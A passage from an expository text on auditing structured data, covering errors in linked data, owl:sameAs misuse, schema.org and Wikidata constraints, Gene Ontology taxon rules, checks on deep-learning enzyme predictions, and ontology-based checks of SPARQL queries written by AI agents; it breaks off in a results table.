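For *Weaving the Pedantic Web* (2010), Hogan, Harth and colleagues collected about 55,000 RDF documents from across the web in April 2009. The documents contained 12.5 million statements. They found that 14.3 percent of the statements used relations that no vocabulary in the crawl defined, and that 72 percent of the documents had at least one such statement.

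Publishers had invented some of the terms and misspelled others. The blogging site LiveJournal used a "tagLine" relation as if it belonged to Friend of a Friend (FOAF), a popular vocabulary for describing people, which had no such relation. LiveJournal also used "image" where FOAF has "img", and another site wrote "neighbour" for "neighbours" in about 100,000 statements.

A person can guess what an undefined term such as "image" means, but a reasoner has nothing that connects it to "img". RDF allows undefined terms, so the reasoner reports no error. An undefined relation also has no declared domain or range, so a statement that uses it is unlikely to contradict anything. Data that used undefined terms was therefore less likely to fail a consistency check than data whose terms were defined.

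Where publishers had used defined terms, a reasoner could find real errors. Hogan and colleagues found 1,329 cases of something belonging to two disjoint classes. FOAF declares that nothing is both a person and a document, but 232 things in the crawl were both. One cause was a program that republished data about Wikipedia's users and gave each user the same web address as their profile page. Experts made errors too. Some of the faulty files in the paper belonged to its own authors, and OpenCyc, the free part of Cyc, had 6,161 statements that used plain text where its own declarations required a link to another thing.

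That is about one disjointness clash for every 9,400 statements, but the low rate is not very reassuring because the vocabularies ruled out so little. No statement in the crawl declared one class the complement of another or directly declared two named things different. Hogan and colleagues also caution that their figures are illustrative, since their crawl was small even for its time. In a later crawl of four million documents, described in Hogan (2020) in *The Semantic Web*, researchers found 301,000 inconsistencies, all but about 7,000 of which concerned the format or type of a value.

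### Turning vocabularies into tests

In *Test-driven Evaluation of Linked Data Quality* (2014), Kontokostas, Westphal and colleagues gave up the open-world reading and treated the vocabularies' rules as constraints. They wrote 17 query templates with blanks. One template compares two values of the same item. Filled in with "birth date", "death date" and "is later than", it becomes a query that lists everyone whose recorded birth date is later than their recorded death date. A program read the domains, ranges, disjointness statements and similar rules in 297 vocabularies and filled in the templates to produce 32,293 tests. The team added a few dozen tests by hand and ran the relevant tests from the whole set on five datasets.

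| Dataset | Errors | Errors per item described | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English DBpedia | 63.6 million | 2.55 | 34% |
| Dutch DBpedia | 5.4 million | 1.11 | Not calculated |
| LinkedGeoData, from OpenStreetMap | 57.7 million | 1.11 | 9% |
| Spanish National Library | 27.9 million | 3.74 | 69% |
| Library of Congress | 9.4 million | 0.18 | 34% |

Coverage is an average of six measures of how much of the data the tests touch. It helps explain why the Spanish National Library did worst, even though Kontokostas and colleagues had chosen it as an example of high-quality data. Its vocabularies were also the richest, so there were more rules for its data to break. LinkedGeoData, whose large vocabulary contained few rules, had less than a third as many errors per item. A publisher could therefore improve its score by deleting rules.

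The error counts also depend heavily on a few omissions. In English DBpedia, about nine in ten errors were domain or range violations, while only 92 involved things recorded under two disjoint classes. DBpedia links each item to its source Wikipedia article through a FOAF relation between things and documents, but never states that the articles are documents. This and a similar omission involving another vocabulary caused 33 million errors. An OWL reasoner would have inferred that the articles are documents. In the Library of Congress data, 99.9 percent of the errors came from the declared domain of a single relation. Kontokostas and colleagues accept that such violations alone do not make a dataset bad.

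The handwritten tests seem more useful, but they also raised false alarms. They found 7,000 books in English DBpedia with badly formed ISBNs and nine places with impossible longitudes. The test for people born after their deaths returned 509 results, some of them false because the records gave only a month and a day. Another test flagged 163,000 postcodes as badly formed in the English edition and 102,000 in the Dutch one. The paper's printed example of a postcode test accepts exactly five digits, which suits Germany but would reject every correct postcode in the Netherlands. If the team ran that version, many of the postcodes it flagged were probably correct.

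The tests are readable, so anyone can make this objection more than a decade later and rerun the query with a better rule. Readable tests also let Kontokostas and colleagues trace 33 million errors to two missing kinds of statement. But the raw totals mainly show how rarely anyone had checked the data against the rules before.

### What one identity link commits a publisher to

Because the Semantic Web has no central authority for names, OWL provides the relation owl:sameAs to connect different names for the same thing. A publisher who uses it asserts that the two names refer to one thing, and therefore that whatever is true under one name is true under the other:

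(a = b ∧ P(a)) ⇒ P(b)

Suppose a library links its entry for the novel *Dracula* to a film site's entry for the 1931 film. The person who made the link may have meant only that the two are related. But a reasoner will infer that the novel has a running time and that Bram Stoker wrote the film in 1897. It will report a contradiction only if somebody has stated that nothing can be both a novel and a film, or if the merged entry breaks some other rule.

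The error also spreads to other sites, because identity is transitive. If 30 names for the novel are already linked to one another, and so are 20 names for the film, one mistaken link between the groups implies that every name for the novel refers to the same thing as every name for the film. Counting both directions, that adds 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 identity statements, and anything a site has published about one work also applies to the other. Removing the link undoes the damage once someone has found it.

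A reasoner can even merge things that nobody has linked, as with the two names for Tom's mother. In FOAF, an email address can belong to only one person, so two entries with the same address must describe the same person. To protect people from spam, many sites replaced the address with a scrambled code computed from it. Some sites computed the code even when a user left the email field blank, using only the prefix "mailto:", so all these users had the same code.

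Hogan and colleagues found 986 entries with this code in their crawl, and a Google search for it at the time returned nearly two million results. The reasoner would conclude that the 986 entries all described one person and derive 986 × 986, or about 972,000, identity statements. If each entry appeared in eight other statements, substituting the names for one another would produce about 7.8 million more. The rule is sensible and the reasoner applied it correctly, but to a blank field that looked like a real value. Hogan and colleagues recommend that publishers check what users enter and that reasoners ignore a short list of known empty values.

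Deliberate links are harder to filter because publishers use them with different meanings in mind. In *When owl:sameAs isn't the Same*, Halpin, Hayes and colleagues (2010) distinguished several such uses. Some publishers linked things that were only very similar. Others linked a thing to a representation of it, as one might link a town to its web page. Still others linked two descriptions of the same thing that held only in different contexts. Cyc would have put those two descriptions in separate microtheories, but an owl:sameAs link merges them everywhere.

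*Detecting Erroneous Identity Links on the Web using Network Metrics* (Raad, 2018) calls the alignment of linked data "currently broken". *Constructing and cleaning identity graphs in the LOD Cloud* (Raad, Beek and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of more than 500 million published owl:sameAs statements. These imply 35 billion more, about seventy for each published statement.

Raad's method looks for wrong links using only the pattern of links. Names for the same thing tend to form a dense cluster, because many sites link them to each other, so a lone link between two dense clusters, such as the one between the novel and the film, is suspicious. The method gives every link an error score, and users can discard the links that score worst. Raad, Beek and colleagues conclude that people can still use the data this way while limiting the harm from bad links. A high score is only evidence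 of an error, though. The method also needs no vocabulary rules to compute it, so the logic that made each wrong link harmful gave little help in finding it.

### Meaning in the names

Under RDF's formal semantics, names are as arbitrary as the symbols in McDermott's test. *Are Names Meaningful?* (de Rooij, Beek and colleagues, 2016) measured how far publishers' names are from being arbitrary.

De Rooij and colleagues looked for mutual information between the text of an item's name and what the data records about the item, such as its classes. If names were arbitrary, there would be none. Across hundreds of thousands of datasets, they found that many names did carry such information, and they calculated a minimum amount for each dataset. The real amount may well be larger, since a name can also contain information that the data does not record.

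Linked data may therefore seem clear to a human reader because of its names, so that clarity is only weak evidence that its declared rules are adequate. But an auditor can compare the names with the formal data, as with SNOMED CT's concept names. If an item's address contains the word "city" and the data classifies the item as a person, either the address or the classification is probably wrong.

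### Schema.org: some data is better than none

Schema.org is a vocabulary for describing recipes, events, products and other things on web pages. Guha created it, and the major search engines launched it together in 2011. A search engine can use the markup to show a recipe's cooking time in its results. According to Provo, Guha said in a 2013 talk that Cyc's developers had expected their product to "wake up", whereas the Semantic Web's aim was to get web developers to add somewhat meaningful markup.

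This modest aim led schema.org to use a weaker logic than standard RDF. In RDF, giving a relation two domains means that whatever has it belongs to both classes. An "address" relation with the domains Person, Organization and Place would make anything with an address all three at once. Schema.org instead uses a relation called "domainIncludes", which lists the classes on which publishers are expected to use a term but does not imply that anything belongs to them. It treats ranges the same way. A page that should link to an entry for its author can instead give the author's name as text. Guha, Brickley and Macbeth (2016), in *Schema.org*, defend such choices on the grounds that the vocabulary had to be easy for millions of webmasters who would never study logic.

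Schema.org has been widely adopted. Hogan, Lassila and Hendler report that most websites now contain data in JSON-LD, a format that schema.org's users favour for embedding RDF in web pages. Hogan had earlier cited schema.org as evidence that publishers across the web can agree on definitions if the definitions are lightweight and the incentive is strong enough. But Meusel and Paulheim (2015), in *Heuristics for Fixing Common Errors in Deployed Schema.org Microdata*, observed that some of the mistakes typical of linked data also occur in schema.org markup.

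An auditor can read what a page declares, but an automated reasoner can rarely find a contradiction in it, because schema.org's designers removed most of what a reasoner could use to detect one. Most of the remaining checking is left to search engines, which can require certain fields before they display a recipe in a special format. Publishers therefore have a stronger reason to include a cooking time than to make sure it is accurate.

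### Wikidata: warnings that editors can ignore

Wikidata is a public knowledge graph that started in 2012 and now describes more than a hundred million things. Volunteers can edit it much like Wikipedia. They can also attach constraints to its relations, for instance that a person should have only one date of birth, or that a place of birth should be a place. If an edit breaks a constraint, even one the community has marked as mandatory, the site saves the edit and displays a warning beside the statement. Editors can also list exceptions to a constraint.

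There are good reasons not to block such edits. Two reliable sources may give different birth dates for a medieval king, and Wikidata lets editors record both with a reference for each. Rules that seem obvious can also be false. Hogan mentions Bosco, a dog whom the people of Sunol, California, elected mayor. A strict rule that every mayor is a person would either block this fact or, on an open-world reading, imply that Bosco is a person. A warning lets editors record the fact and still use the rule to flag more doubtful entries.

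The arrangement suits an auditor better than schema.org's because each violation can be traced to a particular rule and statement, both of which anyone can see. But nobody has to act on the warning. A violation may be an error, an exception or a sign that the rule is bad, and only a volunteer with time to investigate can determine which.

### Neglected before language models

Hogan and colleagues crawled the web in 2009, Schema.org had dropped the strict rules by 2011, and Kontokostas and colleagues ran their tests in 2013. Language models that could read an ordinary web page well came years later, so they cannot be the reason publishers used undefined terms or no browser had the button. A simpler explanation is that careful publishing took publishers time, while the benefit went to programs that mostly did not exist yet.

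Learned models did weaken the case for finishing the work. One criticism of the Semantic Web that Hogan reviewed in 2020 was that machine learning would make it redundant before it took off. The counter-argument was that, without structured data in web pages, tasks from the original plan such as finding a suitable clinic and booking an appointment would need a general form of AI "as yet without precedent". Language models have since made this argument outdated, because they can read the opening hours on a clinic's page without any markup. Hogan, Lassila and Hendler now favour combining the two approaches, since they think it too optimistic to entrust health care decisions to neural networks alone.

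On the open web, the switch to learned models displaced very little actual checking, but it put at risk the chance to start checking later. Kontokostas and colleagues could test data against vocabularies that were not designed for such tests, because the rules were public and still attached to the data. Hogan and colleagues found that 14.3 percent of statements used undefined relations, an embarrassing figure, but they could calculate it only because the other relations had definitions. Nobody can calculate the corresponding figure for a language model, because it has no published list of the concepts it is supposed to use.

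## The Gene Ontology: rules that catch impossible annotations

Volunteers investigate Wikidata's warnings, whereas professionals do this for the Gene Ontology (GO), a vocabulary for describing what genes do. A consortium of research databases published GO in 2000 and still maintains it. The databases' curators read papers and record the findings in GO's terms.

The Gene Ontology (GO) had 39,906 terms in July 2025, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025). The terms describe molecular functions, such as catalysing a particular reaction; larger biological processes, such as copying DNA; and places in the cell. An annotation assigns one of these terms to a gene product, usually a protein, and includes a code for the type of evidence. By then, GO had more than 1.1 million annotations based on experiments, from over 185,000 papers.

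Programs produce far more annotations than curators do, often by copying them from well-studied proteins to similar ones in other species. In *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (2014), Huntley, Sawford and colleagues put the total at over 200 million in November 2013, about 99 percent of them automatic. Curators could never read them all, so any thorough check must also be automatic.

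GO's terms form a hierarchy, with links such as "is a" and "part of". Under the true path rule, an annotation to a term also holds for all the term's ancestors. For example, the nucleolus is part of the cell nucleus, so a protein in the nucleolus is also in the nucleus, and a search for nuclear proteins will find it.

### A chicken gene for making milk

GO covers all species, so its definitions avoid mentioning particular ones. It defines lactation as "The secretion of milk by the mammary gland", without adding that only mammals do this. A curator knows that chickens don't produce milk, but a program that copies annotations between similar proteins might copy "lactation" from a cow gene to a chicken gene.

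Deegan, Dimmer and Mungall (2010), in *Formalization of taxon-based constraints to detect inconsistencies in annotation and ontology development*, wrote this kind of knowledge down as rules. An "only in taxon" rule restricts a term to one group of species, or taxon, and a "never in taxon" rule excludes a group. Lactation doesn't need a rule of its own, because it is below "mammary gland development" in the hierarchy and that term has the rule "only in mammals". Two steps of logic connect this rule to the chicken:

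has(G, A) ∧ below(A, B) ⇒ has(G, B)

only_in(B, T) ∧ ¬from(G, T) ⇒ ¬has(G, B)

Here "has" means that a gene is annotated to a term, and "below" means that one term is a kind of another, a part of it or something that occurs in it. Let G be the chicken gene, A lactation, B mammary gland development and T the mammals. By the first line, the true path rule, G is annotated to mammary gland development because it is annotated to lactation. The second line implies that G cannot have that annotation, because chickens aren't mammals. These conclusions are contradictory, so the program flags the gene. The same rule applies to every other term below mammary gland development, including terms that editors add later.

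The program must also establish that a chicken is not a mammal. It can infer this from the chicken's absence among the mammals, which is a closed-world reading. On linked data, this reading produced millions of apparent errors that were really gaps in the records. It is much safer here because the standard taxonomy gives each species one place in a single tree. Deegan and colleagues used the full taxonomy of 357,849 groups so that the rules would also cover species new to GO, such as the Seminole bat.

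### What the weekly checks found

In January 2010 the system had 443 "only" rules and two "never" rules. A script applied them once a week and sent the violations to the groups that had made the annotations. Deegan and colleagues published results for about 1.66 million annotations:

| Type of evidence | Annotations | Rule violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, general code | 5,360 | 977 | 18.23% |
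| Statement by a paper's authors, with a traceable source | 46,888 | 4,070 | 8.68% |
| Direct laboratory assay | 105,764 | 12 | 0.01% |
| Effect of a mutation | 88,283 | 84 | 0.10% |
| Similar sequence, assigned by a curator | 228,605 | 85 | 0.04% |
| Automatic | 844,441 | 639 | 0.08% |
| All types, including those not listed | 1,658,035 | 5,874 | 0.35% |

Surprisingly, the two worst types of annotation were assigned by hand. Many of their violations concerned viruses, and most of those came from one database, Reactome, whose annotations placed viral proteins in the "endosome lumen", the inside of a small compartment in a cell. Viruses have no such compartments of their own, so the correct term was "host endosome lumen". The curators had probably understood the biology but chosen the wrong term. Without the first two rows, 827 violations remain, and 77 percent of them came from automatic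 annotations.

These shares reflect only broken rules, so they are a poor guide to how many annotations were false. If a program assigns a mouse gene the wrong function, but other mouse genes have that function, no species rule will flag the error.

Violations were often most useful as clues to larger faults. The checks found two fruit-fly annotations to the light reaction of photosynthesis and eight to the bacterial flagellum, the tail bacteria swim with. An automatic pipeline had matched fly proteins to short sequence patterns on weak evidence, and a mapping file had turned the patterns into GO terms. FlyBase, the fruit-fly database, made the matching stricter, which removed the impossible annotations and made its other automatic annotations more reliable. Another pipeline had copied "in utero embryonic development" from a mammal gene to bird genes in 144 annotations.

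Sometimes the fault was in the ontology. Curators had annotated bacterial genes to "sensory perception", defined in GO as receiving a stimulus, converting it to a molecular signal and recognising it. Bacteria arguably do all of this. But the term's ancestors included "cognition", so the true path rule implied that bacteria had cognition too. The curators had followed the definition, which conflicted with the hierarchy the program used. GO's editors added "This is a neurological process" to the definition, and the source database deleted the bacterial annotations.

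The rules could also be wrong. The first rule for photosynthesis allowed only green plants and bacteria, and Deegan and colleagues had to add two more groups when correct annotations violated it. They deliberately started with rules that were too strict and loosened them as such cases appeared. The figures in the table come from the loosened rules, so they don't show how many false alarms the first versions raised.

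Some real exceptions to the rules remained. For example, a virus that infects marine bacteria carries a gene for part of the photosynthetic machinery. The curators kept the rule and ignored the warning for this gene, much as Wikidata's editors can list an exception to a rule.

### 1.6 million errors

Huntley and colleagues write that the consortium found and corrected about 1.6 million wrong annotations when it first introduced the rules, which would be nearly 3 percent of the 56 million available in January 2010. Their only source is the 2010 paper, which lists 5,874. That paper left out UniProt's automatic annotations because there were too many to process at the time, and those annotations may account for the difference. But 1.6 million is also close to the number of annotations that Deegan and colleagues checked, so Huntley and colleagues may have mistaken the number checked for the number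 found wrong.

UniProt's software deletes some annotations that break a rule, such as "peroxisome" for a protein from *Entamoeba*, a group of single-celled organisms that lack peroxisomes. It corrects others, for example by changing "cytoplasm" to "host cell cytoplasm" for a viral protein. The software that curators use also stops them from entering annotations that break a rule.

UniProt prefers to fix errors at the source. One mapping file assigned a mitochondrial enzyme complex to a protein family that also occurs in bacteria, which have no mitochondria. The fix was to assign the parent term, which doesn't mention mitochondria, but this made the annotation less informative for the other species. A predictor could satisfy every species rule by assigning only very general terms, so auditors also need to check how specific its terms are.

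### Where more rules come from

Curators add rules as they notice the need for them, which is slow with 40,000 terms and hundreds of thousands of species. GO can also take some rules from other ontologies. *The Gene Ontology resource* (2020) gives an example from the Cell Ontology, which restricts leukocytes (white blood cells) to vertebrates. Monocytes are leukocytes, so a reasoner can infer that "monocyte differentiation" occurs only in vertebrates.

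A program can also derive rules from the annotations. *FunTaxIS-lite* (Bianca, Ispano and colleagues, 2023) finds terms with at least 500 annotations in the whole database but none in a given group of species, and forbids them for that group. This extended the consortium's rules by 300 percent on average. Using the rules to filter the output of two prediction methods for four species improved average scores by 3 to 42 percent. The largest gain was for a bacterium in an unusually hard test, in which the predictors had no other bacterial proteins to compare it with.

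Such rules treat a function as absent if nobody has recorded it. Deegan and colleagues had warned about this in 2010. At the time, GO might have had annotations for the development of stipules, small outgrowths at the base of a leaf, only from thale cress, because nobody had annotated other plants, which may well have stipules too. The threshold of 500 annotations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

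Even curators' review misses some impossible annotations. Bianca and colleagues found that in June 2023, two proteins from the parasites that cause sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis still had a manually reviewed annotation to a part of the chloroplast, although neither parasite has chloroplasts.

### A neural network with checkable answers

GO's rules also work on annotations from a system whose internal workings nobody can read. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepECtransformer, a neural network that predicts which reaction an enzyme catalyses from its amino acid sequence. It outputs Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, an international four-level classification. For example, 2.3.1.189 is mycothiol synthase, and the initial 2 marks it as a transferase, an enzyme that moves a chemical group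 from one molecule to another.

The dataset for training and testing the network had 22 million enzyme sequences and 2,802 EC numbers. For each EC number, the network calculates a score between 0 and 1 and assigns the number if the score exceeds a threshold. If no score is high enough, DeepECtransformer uses a conventional search for similar proteins instead. On about two million test sequences, 97 percent of the EC numbers it assigned were correct, and it found 95 percent of those it should have. When rare EC numbers counted as much as common ones, these figures fell to 85 and 79 percent.

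Each EC number has a published definition, unlike the numbers inside the network, and many have an equivalent GO term. A program can therefore translate a prediction into GO, add the term's ancestors and apply the same rules it would apply to a curator's annotation. A learned model's answers can be checked this way as long as they use a vocabulary shared with other systems, but the check doesn't show how the network arrived at them.

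The check also depends on translating EC numbers into GO terms. Kim and colleagues noted that in July 2023 only 5,216 of the 8,056 complete EC numbers had GO terms. If a prediction has no GO term, none of GO's rules apply to it.

They then ran DeepECtransformer on 1,569 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* whose functions were poorly understood. It predicted EC numbers for 464 of them. They picked three of these for test-tube experiments, and all three had the predicted activity.

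### 453 predictions checked by hand

One of the three was YciO, which the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied more than a decade earlier. As Thomas (2025) recounts in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, de Crécy-Lagard knew from this work that the prediction was wrong, and decided to look at the others. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, compared 453 of the predictions with databases and published experiments:

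| Verdict | Predictions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but not new | 136 | UniProt already listed the function |
| Correct but less precise | 27 | UniProt already had a more specific description |
| Correct and new | 3 | Publications that UniProt had missed confirmed it |
| Uncertain | 42 | The evidence neither confirmed nor refuted it |
| Wrong: confused with a relative | 42 | The function belongs to a related protein |
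| Wrong: otherwise refuted | 77 | Published evidence contradicts it |
| Wrong: repeated | 126 | Many proteins received the same number, mostly without resembling the enzymes it describes |

Of the predictions, 166 were correct (37 percent) and 245 were wrong (54 percent). Only three of the correct predictions were new. UniProt listed the same EC number for 121 of the 136 known functions, and 87 percent of those entries were already in the version that supplied the training data, so the network may have memorised them.

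DeepECtransformer's 97 percent precision on the test set was therefore a poor guide to its performance on these proteins. Kim and colleagues had drawn the test sequences at random from the same pool as the training data, whereas biologists had so far failed to identify the functions of these proteins.

### Which errors a rule could catch

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues did not run GO's rules on the predictions, so their paper does not report what share of the wrong answers the rules would have flagged. Their examples do show which kinds of error a rule could catch.

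The clearest case is YjhQ, which DeepECtransformer labelled as mycothiol synthase even though *E. coli* doesn't make mycothiol. If GO had a rule restricting mycothiol synthesis to the species that carry it out, it would flag this prediction just as the rule about mammals flags the chicken gene.

A rule about pathways could flag it without any list of species. Cells make mycothiol in several steps, and *E. coli* lacks the genes for the others, so an enzyme for one step would be useless there. Tawfiq, Kulmanov and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations*, developed tests of this kind. They ask whether all the functions that a predictor assigns to a genome could exist together in one living organism:

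- *Completeness*: the genome has the functions that life requires, such as copying DNA.
- *Coherence*: if one function depends on another, the genome has both.
- *Consistency*: no two functions exclude each other, as photosynthesis and the development of neurons do.

A reasoner found 5,038 dependencies of one function on another in GO. Tawfiq and colleagues added 474 pathways from a database of metabolism. For the dependencies in GO, the coherence of a genome is

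(1 − |M| / |R|) × 100

where R is the set of dependencies that apply to the predicted functions and M is the set of those that the genome fails to meet. If 200 dependencies apply and 30 are unmet, coherence is 85 percent. Curators' annotations of six well-studied organisms largely passed all three tests. Tawfiq and colleagues also tested seven prediction methods, and none produced a set of functions with which an organism could live.

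A low score doesn't show which prediction is wrong. The score would also improve if the predictor assigned the missing mycothiol steps to some other *E. coli* proteins, although this would add errors. The score is therefore more useful for finding suspicious predictions than for ranking predictors.

Repeated predictions need a different rule. DeepECtransformer labelled 12 of the proteins as histidine kinases, enzymes that help bacteria respond to their surroundings. None of the 12 resembled a known histidine kinase family, and experiments had already established other functions for eight of them. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that the network defaults to labels that are common in its training data. Limiting how many proteins may share a label would work poorly, because *E. coli* has 29 annotated histidine kinases. Requiring any protein labelled a histidine kinase to resemble a known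 family would have flagged all 12, but it would also flag the first member of any new family.

Other errors were hard to catch with general rules but easy to catch by checking published experiments. The network assigned YrhB a function that another *E. coli* protein, QueD, already performs. That alone doesn't rule out the annotation, because two enzymes in a cell can do the same job. But a published experiment had found that *E. coli* loses the activity when its *queD* gene is defective, so YrhB cannot be supplying it.

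No rule of this sort would have caught the error in YciO's annotation. The network assigned YciO the function of its relative TsaC, an enzyme that helps modify transfer RNA, which cells need to build proteins. *E. coli* carries out this reaction, so the prediction breaks no rule about species or pathways. YciO even shares most of the amino acids at TsaC's active site, where the reaction takes place. Kim and colleagues had examined which parts of YciO the network weighted most, and these matched a known signature of TsaC's family. Looking inside the network would therefore have made an auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

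The laboratory test was misleading too. Kim and colleagues measured some TsaC activity in YciO and noted that it exceeded published values for the corresponding enzyme of another bacterium. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found that YciO's activity was about 20,000 times weaker than that of *E. coli*'s own TsaC under similar conditions. They think this activity may be left over from a common ancestor. Experiments in living cells are more convincing. According to Thomas, de Crécy-Lagard's earlier research had shown that *E. coli* needs TsaC even when it produces extra YciO. YciO's function is still unknown.

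It may be possible to spot doubtful predictions by examining the network itself. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues estimated how much each amino acid influenced a prediction. In correct predictions, a few positions stood out, often ones known to matter for the reaction. In all three groups of wrong predictions, the influence was almost the same at every position. But these are averages over whole groups, and they don't establish that the method could identify an individual wrong prediction.

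### Building the rules into predictors

Most of these checks happen after a model has made its prediction, but some recent predictors use GO earlier. The review *Artificial Intelligence Powers Protein Functional Annotation* (2026) notes that the raw scores of deep-learning models often conflict with GO's hierarchy and need correcting. A model might score a protein 0.8 for being in the nucleolus but only 0.6 for being in the nucleus, which is impossible because the nucleolus is part of the nucleus. A simple correction raises the nucleus score to 0.8, which makes the scores consistent but increases the error if the protein isn't in the nucleus.

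*ProtGO* (2025) includes a protein's species in the network's input, adding it to the protein's representation with a weight of about 0.1. The network can then learn that chicken proteins rarely have mammalian functions. This makes impossible annotations less likely but, unlike a rule, doesn't exclude them. That could help with true exceptions like the virus with a photosynthesis gene, but an auditor can no longer point to the rule that a prediction broke.

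Other developers use GO in training. Aleksander and colleagues describe rBio, a language model for cell biology from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. During training, rBio receives a higher reward when its answers agree with GO, so GO serves as a "soft verifier". They also mention predictors that learn from GO's logical statements and do better than those that use the sequence alone.

This could improve the models, but it makes GO less useful for auditing them. A model that learned to satisfy certain rules will probably pass a later check against them, including on proteins where its answer is wrong. An auditor would need rules or experiments that were not used in training.

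The cleanest way to test predicted annotations is against new experiments. *LAFA* (Phan, 2026) describes a system that scores predictors on proteins whose functions researchers determined only later. Its first test set contains 7,401 proteins that gained experimental annotations between September 2025 and March 2026. This method tests whether predictions are true, even where no rule applies, but only for proteins that researchers have since studied.

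Some newer systems add an explanation in ordinary language. DynaReason-Pro, described in *Beyond Static Structures* (2026), predicts GO terms, then gives them to a language model, which describes what the protein does. A program can use the rules to check the GO terms but not the explanation. If a term is wrong, the language model may still write a plausible explanation for it.

GO does not include the predictions from the latest international competition because they were still too imprecise, according to Aleksander and colleagues. Curators also tested whether language models could write definitions for new terms. Some of the definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed the errors.

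### Language models that read proteins

General-purpose language models can now annotate proteins too. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) tested four of them in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*. Mungall also co-wrote the 2010 paper on species rules.

In one test, the models had to decide from the sequence whether an enzyme was active. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon called all 20 normal kinases active, and called none of them active after the researchers replaced one amino acid that the reaction needs. To check whether the models were reacting to any change at all, the researchers made the same type of replacement at unimportant positions. Fable 5.2 called all 58 of these altered enzymes active, but only 3 of 58 with a change at a critical position. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse on most of the tests.

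The models were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The three stronger models also made an error similar to the one about YciO. They called the worm protein kin-32 an active kinase, and it has all the usual features of one, but UniProt lists it as inactive because it showed no activity in a laboratory test. That test used mouse cells, so the protein may still be active in the worm, but its sequence alone cannot show whether it is.

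Mungall and Joachimiak therefore suggest having the model propose annotations and other tools check them, for example by comparing the protein with well-studied relatives. They haven't yet tested whether this improves annotation, but in one case such a comparison supported the models' answer over the database's. UniProt lists the ninth amino acid of the enzyme YrfG as the one that starts its reaction, while the three models gave the sixteenth. In seven related enzymes where experiments have identified this amino acid, it lines up with YrfG's sixteenth. UniProt had inferred the position from similar proteins, and no rule about species or pathways would have flagged the mistake.

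## UniProt, 2026: ontologies as checks on the answers of AI agents

UniProt grew from 22 billion RDF statements in 2016, according to its consortium's overview *UniProt*, to more than 217 billion by 2026. Anyone can search it online in the query language SPARQL, but few biologists know how. In *TogoMCP*, Kinjo, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) describe a Japanese portal to UniProt and dozens of other life-science databases. The portal receives over ten million queries a month, and they estimate that people start only 0.4 percent of them.

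A biologist can now ask a question in English and have an AI agent, here a language model with access to the database, translate it into SPARQL, run the query and report the result. In early trials by Kinjo and colleagues, models without a description of the database often wrote syntactically valid queries that meant the wrong thing, for instance because they used relations the database doesn't have. A user who can't read SPARQL is unlikely to notice the error.

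An ontology seems like a natural check on such queries because it lists the classes and relations they may use. Latent Space's *Ontologies Are So Back* describes a popular 2026 conference talk in which the computer scientist Frank Coyle recommended ontologies as "logical guardrails" for agents. One of his slides called an OWL axiom "a rule a machine enforces". Machines don't enforce OWL axioms this way by default, but developers can turn OWL statements into closed-world constraints. Orzechowski and colleagues measured how well such constraints tell wrong answers from right ones.

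### Three questions about Dublin

The small ontology of people and cities is enough to illustrate what can happen:

| Question | The agent's query, in words | Query | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Find Dublin's birthDate | Wrong | Flags it: birthDate is for people, and Dublin is a city |
| Which cities is Dublin twinned with? | Find everything linked to Dublin by twinnedWith | Right | Flags it: the ontology has no relation called twinnedWith |
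| Who is the oldest person born in Dublin? | Of the people whose birthPlace is Dublin, find the one with the latest birthDate | Wrong | Passes it |

The check catches the error about Dublin's founding, but the agent would probably have detected it anyway, because the query returns nothing. Dublin has no birth date in the database.

The flag on the twin cities is a false alarm, because the database uses the relation twinnedWith but the ontology doesn't declare it. An agent that acts on the flag may replace a correct query with a wrong one.

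The query about the oldest person returns the youngest. The check finds no error because the query uses its classes and relations properly and the result is a person born in Dublin. Finding the mistake requires comparing the query with the question, which the check does not do.

### Seven models and three sources of ontology

Orzechowski and colleagues gave seven language models 210 questions about UniProt, three times each, which produced 4,410 answers. A third of the questions were simple lookups, and the rest required the agent to combine several facts. A program generated the questions from seven templates, each with a correct query, so the team could score the answers automatically. If two plausible readings of a question led to different answers, its wording had to specify the intended reading.

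They compared checks built from three sources:

- *Expert-written*: the ontology that UniProt itself publishes.
- *Data-derived*: a summary, compiled by a program, of which classes, relations and types of value occur together in UniProt at least five times.
- *Written by a language model*: Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three ontologies from a summary of the data, and three more from a "masked" summary, in which meaningless labels replaced the names.

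The masked version is much like McDermott's renaming test. A model that sees only G1 and G2 has to rely on the patterns in the data rather than on what it learned about proteins in training.

Each check tests whether the ontology declares the terms in a query, and whether the items the query matched belong to the classes that the ontology requires. If a check flags an answer, the agent can revise it once. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags.

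Before running any test question, the team recorded its main claims, the statistical tests and how large a difference would matter. This prevented them from choosing the most favorable comparisons afterwards. They also predicted that three comparisons would probably be inconclusive, and all three were.

### Flags little better than chance

Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the checks could examine, and 15.5 percent of these were wrong. The last column gives the share of each check's flags that were for wrong answers. For the language model's ontologies, this share is calculated from the other two columns.

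| Check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Language model, masked names (average of three) | 5.0% | 1.8% | about 34% |
| Language model, real names, draft 1 | 6.7% | 3.2% | about 28% |
| Language model, real names, draft 2 | 8.6% | 6.6% | about 19% |
| Language model, real names, draft 3 | 43.4% | 24.3% | about 25% |
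| Flag only empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |

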